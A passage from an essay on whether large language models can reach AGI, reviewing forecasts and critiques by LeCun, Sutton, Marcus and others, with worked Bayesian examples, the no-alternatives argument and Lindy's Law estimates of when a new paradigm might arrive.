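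LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a summary that leaves out unpredictable details. Another network predicts the next summary from the current one. The main difficulty is that the encoder can give every frame the same summary, which makes the summaries easy to predict but useless. If training avoids this, the system can plan by searching for a series of actions that it predicts will reach its goal. LeCun says a pure LLM does not do this kind of search.

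LeCun made his clearest dated prediction at Davos in January 2025, when he said he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody in their right mind would then use today's systems, "at least not as the central component". LLMs are still the central component of the leading systems, so there is little visible sign of the change he predicted. The prediction has not failed, though, because its deadline falls between January 2028 and January 2030.

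Alexander's rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten gives a rough estimate of how likely such a change is. If an advance as big as the LLM came nine years ago, there is an even chance of another within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. By that estimate, LeCun's prediction is bold but not absurd.

At Davos LeCun also named four things essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. He said LLMs were "not capable of any of this". By late 2026 he was wrong about reasoning, in any ordinary sense of the word, since systems built on LLMs had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. His claim was also too strong on planning, because agents can complete software projects that take people days. Memory is a mixed case, and he still has a good argument about the physical world.

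LeCun has two replies on reasoning. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose between them are "no longer pure LLMs". He also regards mathematics and programming as unusually predictable. He had contrasted language with the physical world in this way before the 2026 results, so he did not invent the contrast to explain them away. But in January 2025 he said that LLMs could not reason, and he made no exception for mathematics.

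According to HEC Paris, LeCun has also warned that an LLM's predictions can lead to "exponential divergence". If each step has a probability *e* of a mistake that cannot be undone, the probability that all *n* steps are correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With even a one-in-a-million chance of such a mistake per line, a proof as long as the 17.4 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis would succeed about once in 36 million attempts. But mistakes in Lean can be undone, because the checker rejects a faulty line and the author can try again. The argument is much stronger for work in which mistakes go undetected.

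IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November that LeCun still thinks training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. In the usual version of his supporting calculation, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large LLM. However, children who are born blind also reach human-level intelligence, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most. And since leading models already train on images as well as text, their successes and failures do not directly test a claim about text alone.

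### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton objects that an LLM, in its first stage of training, learns what a person would write next, not what would happen next. An animal, by contrast, acts, expects something to happen, and finds out whether it was right. In his view, imitation gives the model no goal of its own, so it has no way to tell a good action from a bad one.

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues from 70 years of AI history that methods which use more computing power, through search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. LLMs fit both descriptions, because they use enormous computing power to absorb human writing. When Patel interviewed him in September 2025, Sutton expected systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs. He also doubted that starting from an LLM and adding experience would work, because in past cases researchers had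 become attached to the human knowledge they started with.

Sutton gave no date for his main prediction, so it cannot yet be proven wrong. His doubt about starting from an LLM is easier to test. AlphaGo Zero supports that doubt, since it became stronger than its predecessor by learning without human games. The reasoning models are evidence against it, because reinforcement learning on mathematics worked so well when it started from an LLM. Developers now put much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, as Sutton would recommend, but they have kept the text prediction that he considers a distraction.

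These models still don't learn from experience in Sutton's full sense, because they stop learning when the company releases them. People who build LLMs also raise this wider objection about continual learning. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that in January Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. The gaps Hassabis listed included learning continuously, learning from a few examples, and long-term memory, and he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. His remark is stronger evidence than the same remark from a rival, because his company sells LLMs and has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

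Companies work around the problem by letting models keep notes, giving them more text to refer to, and releasing new versions every few months. Over short periods this can work very well, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC's games showed. But each game is short, and the skill an employee gains in a year on the job is hard to write down. A direct test would be to give a model the same job for six months without retraining and compare its performance in the last month with the first. Without such tests, it will be hard to know whether continual learning needs a new paradigm or just better notes.

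### Who gets the credit?

The best systems of 2026 combine text prediction, reinforcement learning, ordinary software tools and sometimes a proof checker. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is not a pure LLM. When its source code leaked, he found a central file of 3,167 lines made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He called this "straight out of classical symbolic AI", and says that any system that calls on code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of its work.

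This is true in a sense, but nearly all software contains if-then rules. If using them makes a system neurosymbolic, almost every useful AI product qualifies, and the prediction that AGI will be neurosymbolic is nearly certain to come true. Marcus's 2018 paper also included more demanding ideas, such as building operations like those of a computer chip into the networks themselves. Claude Code is much weaker evidence for those, because it is an ordinary program around a trained network.

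On Hacker News, one commenter accused Marcus of retreating from the claim that LLMs are the wrong approach to the much weaker claim that LLMs need tools. Another replied by accurately quoting Marcus's 2018 paper, which had already called deep learning "one tool among many". Marcus says that many people misremember his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which argued that scaling LLMs would not be enough without symbolic tools. But the title misled readers who took it to mean that deep learning would stall.

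It may be impossible to divide the credit fairly between a model and its tools. Suppose the model alone completes 10 percent of a set of tasks, the tools alone complete none, and the two together complete 60 percent. Removing the tools lowers the score by 50 points, and removing the model lowers it by 60. These losses add up to 110 points, though the system scored only 60. Each side can truthfully say that the part it favours was responsible for most of the result.

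Both sides can therefore explain almost anything:

| Result | A defender of LLMs can say | A critic can say |
|---|---|---|
| Claude helps prove the Riemann hypothesis | an LLM did much of the reasoning | it needed Lean and a gifted mathematician |
| Claude Code writes good software | the model improved | the symbolic tools made it reliable |
| An LLM fails at a long puzzle | the next version will solve it, or it can write a program | LLMs cannot generalise |
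| A robot with a world model does housework | it is another large neural network | LLMs were a dead end |

Alexander's case for extrapolating from LLMs is similarly flexible. He expects extrapolation to work if LLMs reach AGI, and thinks it may also work if they don't, because laboratories would quickly find a new paradigm and continue from where LLMs stopped. Extrapolation could forecast dates well, but accurate forecasts wouldn't show that LLMs were the right paradigm.

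Other critics accept the mathematical results but question their value. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that AI's recent proofs do not. This is a view about the purpose of mathematics, so someone could hold it and still expect LLMs to reach AGI soon.

After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system behind them could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean that doesn't generalize. He said he couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not described the system's design, training or failure rate. Testing the same model with and without Lean, inside and outside mathematics, would give strong evidence about which is right.

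### Was it scaling that succeeded?

Many of these arguments assume that LLMs improved because companies made them bigger. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The long-run growth rate for the largest training runs is fourfold a year, which would have taken them from GPT-4's level to more than 10²⁷ by 2026.

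Kaplan's statement is striking because he led the 2020 research on scaling laws, which describe how predictably language models improve as computing power, data and model size increase. His statement goes a little further than the usual estimates. In the yearly growth figures of Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 to 6, which implies that they account for 45 to 58 percent of its growth on a logarithmic scale. But those figures are long-run averages for the industry, and Kaplan was writing about recent years.

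Scaling alone, with no new core idea, therefore did not produce the models of 2026. Marcus was right about that, as were the language researchers who doubted in 2022 that scaling up existing techniques would be enough. This doesn't show that the missing ingredient was symbolic AI or a world model. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithmic gains come largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Such improvements support the existing paradigm more than any of its rivals.

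Kaplan's statement does not show that the spending was wasted. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments to learn which changes work.

### What the critics still have in their favour

The critics' strongest evidence is that LLMs' abilities remain uneven. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and that prediction has held up well. In 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected that by the end of the year AI would complete half of fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results were easy and cheap to check. By contrast, nobody makes comparable claims about AI running a business.

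80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to measure how well AI does messier work, including simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. These experiments are too few and too odd to show how fast the gap is closing.

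Critics also often complain that neural networks need too much data, but their arguments seem to conflict. Marcus says that people can learn a rule from a few examples while neural networks need thousands or more. LeCun, however, calculates that a small child has taken in as much data as an LLM. Both can be right if early experience teaches children so much that they later need only a few examples. After its long training, an LLM can also learn a new word from one definition. Anyone comparing the two fairly would have to decide whether to count everything a learner has ever seen or only what it sees of the new task.

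Physical tasks are LeCun's best examples. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he says a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a 10-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher in one attempt. According to 凤凰网, he pointed out in October 2026 that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere. Driverless taxis do work in some cities, but they needed far more preparation than a teenager does.

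LeCun attributes this gap to the lack of a world model. A shortage of data could also explain it, since the internet contains trillions of words but very few records of how a hand should move. If LLM-like models become good at housework once companies collect enough of those records, his explanation will look wrong. And if AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, clumsy robots don't show that LLMs will fail to reach it.

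### What the defenders predicted

People who expect LLMs to reach AGI soon have also made predictions that are specific enough to check:

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | by early 2027, AI more skilled than the most capable humans at a wide range of remote work | very unlikely on time |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces the work of all software developers within a year | very unlikely on time |
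| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years | open; close or achieved in mathematics |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | half of white-collar jobs gone within five years | open |

Anthropic's prediction is unusually detailed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists abilities the company says the predicted system would have, including directing experiments, ordering materials, making videos, and working alone for days or weeks as a smart employee would. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Claude is very good at some of this, but Anthropic's best model still fails on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

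The deadline for Amodei's prediction about developers is only weeks away. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but writing code is only part of a developer's work. As with his earlier forecast about coding, the change he predicted is happening, but more slowly than he expected.

Defenders of LLMs can excuse failed predictions as easily as critics can. Someone who predicted that AI would replace developers can say that it now does their typing. Similarly, someone who predicted that LLMs could not reason can say that the system that did wasn't really an LLM. Kahn reports that Altman thinks we are already slipping past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, a claim about as hard to test as one about "true understanding".

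*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids much of this by attaching probabilities to specific tasks. In each of five areas, including video games and mathematics, it gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks. Far more would suggest that the author underestimated AI, and far fewer would suggest that the author overestimated it.

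## How much should progress change one's mind about a paradigm?

When an LLM does something that a critic said it could not do, critics and defenders alike should become more confident that LLMs will reach AGI. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

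The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to the claim that the current paradigm will reach AGI without a new core idea. Her odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. A new model then beats the record on a popular benchmark. She would have considered such a gain 95 percent likely if the claim is true, but still 80 percent likely if it is false, because a paradigm can improve for years before it stalls. Multiplying her odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, gives new odds of about 0.51, so her probability rises only to about 34 percent.

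Suppose instead that the model passes a test that a critic chose in advance because LLMs should fail it, as Chollet did with ARC-AGI. She thinks a pass is 80 percent likely if the claim is true and 20 percent likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her probability rises to about 63 percent.

If LLMs are on the road to AGI, the benchmark record was more likely than the result of the critic's test (95 percent against 80). But it is much weaker evidence for that claim, because it was also much more likely if the claim is false. People who ask only how well a result fits the claim will miss this.

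The same evidence moves people to different places, depending on where they start:

| Starting probability | After the benchmark record | After passing the critic's test | After failing the critic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 31% | 3% |
| 30% | 34% | 63% | 10% |
| 60% | 64% | 86% | 27% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% | 69% |

A sceptic who starts at 10 percent and an enthusiast who starts at 90 percent can therefore both respond correctly to a passed test and still disagree by 66 points. If they keep arguing after the Riemann proof, that doesn't mean either has ignored it.

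The 20 percent is the weak point of the calculation, because it depends on how the model was trained. If a developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, even a paradigm that will never reach AGI might pass half the time. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and would raise the probability from 30 to only 41 percent.

### Ten gains from one cause

A new LLM usually improves on many benchmarks at once. Someone who multiplied her odds by 1.19 for each of ten records would raise her probability from 30 percent to about 70 percent. That would be correct only if the gains were independent, meaning that each record affected how much she should expect the next only by changing her confidence in the paradigm.

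But one better training run can raise all ten scores. After the first record, she should expect the second almost regardless of whether LLMs will reach AGI. Suppose she gives each later record a 99 percent chance if the claim is true and a 98 percent chance if it is false. All ten records together then raise her estimate from 30 percent to about 36 percent.

Announcements pose a different problem because companies choose what to announce. Suppose a company's model has a 20 percent chance of solving any given open problem if its paradigm will reach AGI, and a 10 percent chance if it won't. If outsiders pick one problem beforehand and the model solves it, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise someone's confidence that the paradigm will reach AGI from 30 percent to 46. Now let the company try 20 problems privately and announce a success if it has one. The chance of at least one success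 is 99 percent if the paradigm will reach AGI (1 − 0.8²⁰) and 88 percent if it won't (1 − 0.9²⁰). The likelihood ratio for the announcement is then only 1.13, which would raise that confidence from 30 percent to about 33.

The company could restore most of the lost information by publishing its failures. Four successes in 20 attempts would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Silence would also be informative, because a company with no successes in 20 attempts probably has the weaker kind of paradigm. But outsiders seldom know what a company has tried.

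A gain is better evidence for a paradigm if it costs no more than earlier gains did. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving an LLM's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. A company with enough money can therefore keep buying gains for a while, whether or not its paradigm will ever reach AGI.

### The first-step fallacy

A field can make real progress without getting closer to its goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for overlooking this, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it well known. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the belief that researchers had been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement counted as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming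 that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

In a 1959 paper, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, proposed programs that would reason about everyday life from facts written in logic. Bar-Hillel replied, in comments reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He saw a wide gap between McCarthy's general programme and what McCarthy had managed in one simple example, and he was not persuaded that the first step in bridging it "has already been taken".

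A monkey that is good at climbing will reach the tops of taller and taller trees whether or not monkeys will ever land on the moon. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and each new tree is no evidence that they will. Dreyfus also thought that AI research followed a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018), and expert systems later fitted that pattern well. If approaches that fail usually start with a dramatic success, such a success is only weak evidence that an approach will work.

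Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. Five years later, GPT-3 looks different from the other two. Deep Blue's method of searching through chess moves did not lead to programs that could translate or write software, but developers extended GPT-3's method to both, and then to research mathematics. Mitchell and Dreyfus both named common sense as the great obstacle, and chatbots now answer many of the everyday questions that used to defeat AI. A clever trick for one task is much less likely to produce years of broad gains on largely unrelated tasks than a single early success.

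This is a good reply to anyone who thinks LLMs are another Deep Blue. It is a weaker reply to someone like Sutskever or Hassabis, who thinks that LLMs are powerful and general but still lack something essential, because that view also predicts broad gains. The difference shows up if one splits the 70 percent chance that the claim is false into two parts:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of broad, lasting gains | After |
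|---|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm reaches AGI without a new core idea | 30% | 95% | 40% |
| It is general but stalls before AGI | 50% | 80% | 57% |
| It works only on a narrow range of tasks | 20% | 10% | 3% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Broad gains nearly eliminate the narrow hypothesis, and the other two split most of its probability. Someone who never believed the narrow hypothesis would learn very little from these gains. To choose between the other two, she would need evidence about whatever LLMs supposedly lack, such as a model that gets steadily better at one job for six months without retraining.

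### Is deep learning the only approach that works?

Supporters of deep learning can also point out that nobody has found another approach that comes close. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning in physics. For example, no experiment can yet test string theory, but its supporters trust it partly because decades of work have produced no good rival.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, show that such reasoning can be sound. It has two steps:

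1. If scientists look hard for a rival theory and find none, there are probably few rivals to find.
2. If there are few rivals, the theory that scientists already have is more likely to be right, since they had fewer chances to pick a wrong one.

They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search for rivals must raise the probability of the existing theory at least slightly. The main assumptions are that the more possible rivals there are, the less likely the search is to fail and the less likely the existing theory is to be right. The proof works even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many rivals, as long as she isn't certain of it.

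The proof does not show that the increase is large. A search can also fail because the problem is too hard or because the searchers lack money, equipment or skill. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may support this explanation more than it supports the theory.

In AI, the searches have been very unequal, since rivals of deep learning have had far less money and computing power. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there are few workable rivals and that there are many. She gives deep learning an 80 percent chance of reaching AGI first if there are few and 30 percent if there are many, or 55 percent overall. What she should conclude from the lack of a successful rival depends on how hard people looked:

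| | Well-funded search | Poorly funded search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding no rival if there are few | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of finding no rival if there are many | 30% | 90% |
| New probability for deep learning | 67.5% | 56% |

If the search for competitors to a paradigm was poorly funded, their absence adds one percentage point to confidence in that paradigm. In 1976, Newell and Simon mistakenly counted the absence of competitors as evidence for symbolic AI, even though neural networks had lost most of their funding.

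The argument is stronger against some rivals than others. Purely symbolic AI received most of the money for decades and had its own computers, languages and companies, so its failure to produce general systems is evidence against it. World models have only recently received large sums, so their lack of success so far is much weaker evidence. And most world models are neural networks, so even if they overtook LLMs, deep learning would still have no successful rival.

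Particle physicists also had to consider how specific a theory their evidence supported. From the 1980s, they were convinced that only some version of the Higgs mechanism could explain their data. According to Dawid and colleagues, they therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of the mechanism, but had no particular trust in any one version. Similarly, the failure of everything outside deep learning is a reason to trust deep learning, but not to trust LLMs over other kinds of neural network.

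Ruling out rivals also supports a theory more than it supports a technology. Nature behaves in some definite way, so some theory must describe it, and scientists get closer to that theory by ruling out others. But all existing AI paradigms could fail to reach AGI. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but engineers may not yet have thought of a way to build it.

Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, which Kyle Stanford calls the "problem of unconceived alternatives." *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus, 2009) defends the importance of this problem. In AI, for example, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey could not have chosen the transformer, because its inventors did not publish it until 2017.

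Dawid and colleagues suggest judging the strength of the argument in a given field by that field's record. If similar theories from the same research programme have often turned out right, scientists were probably not choosing at random from a large number of possibilities. Deep learning has a good record, with successes in vision, speech, translation, games and mathematics. But these goals are all narrower than AGI, so reaching them is only moderate evidence that deep learning will reach AGI.

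Other philosophers have questioned the proof itself. It assumes that the number of rivals doesn't depend on how complex the problem is. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) generalises the result to remove that assumption. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument* that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without direct tests. Tushar Menon claimed that the argument has a significant effect only if one starts with implausible beliefs about the number of rivals. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary beliefs are reasonable in a successful field. For AI, this dispute matters less than funding, because even a valid argument is weak if few people have been funded to look for alternatives.

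### Expecting to change one's mind

Someone who already expects impressive new models should not expect to become much more impressed with LLMs when those models arrive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He is writing about the danger from AI, but the reasoning applies to any belief. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If that average is higher than her present probability, she has reason to raise it now.

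She can sometimes predict the direction of the change, although people often think she shouldn't be able to. In the first example above, the person at 30 percent thinks that the benchmark record is 84.5 percent likely (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8), so she should be fairly sure that her probability will soon rise. But it will rise only to 33.7 percent if the record comes, and it will fall to 9.7 percent if it doesn't. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, is still 30 percent.

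As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should see more than a 1/*x* chance that her probability will one day be *x* times as high. A sceptic who gives LLMs a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI should think it at most 50 percent likely that her estimate will ever rise to 20 percent, and at most 20 percent likely that it will ever rise to 50 percent. Likewise, an enthusiast who is 95 percent sure that LLMs will reach AGI should see at most a 10 percent chance that her doubt will ever rise from 5 percent to 50 percent.

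Carlsmith thinks people break these limits because events they expect in the abstract do not feel real until they happen. He imagines someone who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 42 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). But if she has never pictured such a model, she may say 10 percent and be shocked later by something she had predicted. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, so readers who had an opinion in 2023 can check how they reacted.

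He made a similar mistake. In an earlier report, he gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Together, these figures implied that if he were faced with such a system, he would be about 92 percent confident that it would not cause a catastrophe. When he thought about it, he realised he would be much more frightened than that figure suggests.

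A sceptic about LLMs can check her own views in the same way. She might ask how confident she would be in LLMs if they had automated most AI research by 2028. If her answer is 60 percent, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that, then to be consistent she must be at least 30 percent confident today.

Carlsmith also describes cases where a person should expect her worry to grow even though she will probably turn out to be safe. Suppose the passengers on a river boat are 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, a sign after a mile will tell them so. A waterfall would have a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk starts at 8 percent. They will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and their risk will then rise to 10 percent.

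Someone who thinks that LLMs will improve for years and then stall before AGI is in a similar position. She should become slightly more confident in LLMs with each good year, and expect her confidence to fall sharply when they stall. But in the river example the rise is only two points. If her confidence jumps by 20 points with every major release, she probably had not thought through what she expected from the releases.

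A big change is reasonable when the evidence is a surprise. In Kokotajlo's version of its model, the AI Futures Project had given less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up research as much as METR's assessment implied. A large revision therefore made sense, provided METR was right. Writing down a probability before each release lets one tell surprises from expected results. Carlsmith adds that this is no reason to defend an old number, and that a person who realises her earlier estimate was careless should just say "oops" and change it.

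### How long until the next paradigm?

Suppose that someone has weighed all this progress and still thinks AGI needs a new paradigm. Alexander's rule of thumb for how long she should expect to wait, in Astral Codex Ten, is known as Lindy's Law. If the last comparable advance came *t* years ago, then:

chance of another within *x* years = *x*/(*t* + *x*)

This gives his 25 percent chance within three years, because the transformer is nine years old and 3/(9 + 3) is 25 percent. The chance within nine years is 9/(9 + 9), or 50 percent.

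One way to derive the formula is to assume that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. If the next advance comes within *x* years, the gap is at most *t* + *x* years long, so the *t* years since the last advance make up at least *t*/(*t* + *x*) of it. At a random moment, the chance that at least this fraction of the gap has passed is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*), which equals *x*/(*t* + *x*).

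Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with an example. A walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that last erupted ten minutes ago. She would be astonished if the first erupted within the hour, but not if the second did.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same formula from uncertainty about how often advances happen. If they came at a known, constant average rate, as radioactive decays do, the time since the last one would make no difference. But nobody knows the rate for AI paradigms, and each year without an advance suggests that it is low. Suppose that every rate from zero up to some maximum *K* per year is equally likely at the start. Averaged over all these rates, the chance of no advance in *t* years is about 1/(*Kt*) when *t* is long. The chance of waiting another *x* years, after *t*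 years without an advance, is then:

(1/*K*(*t* + *x*)) ÷ (1/*Kt*) = *t*/(*t* + *x*)

Subtracting this from 1 gives Alexander's formula.

The answer depends heavily on which milestone one starts from. These are the results for 2026, using the dates on Alexander's own list:

| Last advance of the necessary size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
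| Reasoning at answer time (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Training from human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

These rows are consistent because bigger advances are rarer, but the formula doesn't determine which row applies. Someone who thinks AGI needs only one more step like reasoning should expect it soon, while someone who thinks the field has been on the wrong track since 1967 should expect a long wait. They already disagreed about what LLMs lack before doing any arithmetic.

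The list was also made in hindsight. Few people in 2017 knew how important the transformer would become. The next paradigm may already exist in a paper that hardly anyone has read, in which case the remaining delay is the time people take to notice it and scale it up.

The physicist Carlton Caves has criticised the formula more directly. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, had used it to predict how long things would last, from Broadway plays to the human species. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that the formula holds for a large sample chosen without regard to age, but not necessarily for a single case whose age is known. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's formula gave each dog a 50 percent chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would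 die before then, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

The rule has also had successes. Ord reports that for each of 44 plays running in New York in 1993, Gott predicted a range that should contain its total run with 95 percent probability. By 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within their ranges. But the ranges were very wide, from just over the play's age at the time to 40 times that age. The rule can also be right about a group of plays as a whole while being badly wrong about the oldest and the newest.

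Ord and Caves disagree about one of Gott's derivations, but both say the formula is for people who know almost nothing else. Caves would use it only where there are no identifiable time scales, so it is useless for dogs, which have a typical lifespan. Paradigms are a better case because they have no known lifespan, but people do know relevant facts about AI research. Alexander himself mentions that good ideas may get harder to find, but that the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI is beginning to help them. He concludes that the next paradigm will probably come sooner than the formula predicts. He may be right, but he bases that conclusion on his view of AI research, and the formula adds little to it.

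The 25 percent is therefore best read as a warning against overconfidence. Someone who says AGI needs a new paradigm and is sure this will take decades should be able to explain why one couldn't turn up within a few years.

### Does the route matter for the date?

Alexander would forecast AGI by extrapolating LLM progress even if LLMs never reach AGI, because he thinks a replacement would come quickly. If LLM progress stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try ideas they already have. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again.

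Air speed records show how this could happen. Astral Codex Ten describes them as the work of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each one improved until it approached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. Someone in the propeller age could have forecast later speeds fairly well by extending the curve, without knowing what a jet engine was. But the record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres per hour for decades, because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next generation.

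Alexander's two arguments partly conflict. If laboratories can find a new paradigm within months of needing one, the time since the transformer is irrelevant. But if the formula is right, the next advance as big as the transformer has a 50 percent chance of taking more than nine years and a 25 percent chance of taking more than 27. The date of AGI would then depend heavily on the route. After expert systems stalled in the late 1980s, deep learning took over 20 years to take off, although the field had far less money and computing power then than it has today.

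Predicting exactly when a trend will end is hard too. Alexander recounts that a team from Wharton, a business school, fitted several curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted that growth would level off. The next model was well above their curve. Alexander applies Lindy's Law to AI scaling, which he dates from 2019, and gets an even chance that the trend will last another seven years and a 22 percent chance (2/(7 + 2)) that it will end within two. This forecast is about AI in general, so the trend could last seven years because LLMs keep improving or because something else replaces them after three.

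If Alexander is right that a new paradigm would start where LLMs stop and progress at the same rate, the date when AGI arrives will be no evidence about which paradigm reached it, because AGI would be expected on the same date either way. Test scores could rise smoothly from one paradigm to the next, as air speeds did. Identifying the paradigm would require looking at how the systems work and what their developers had changed.
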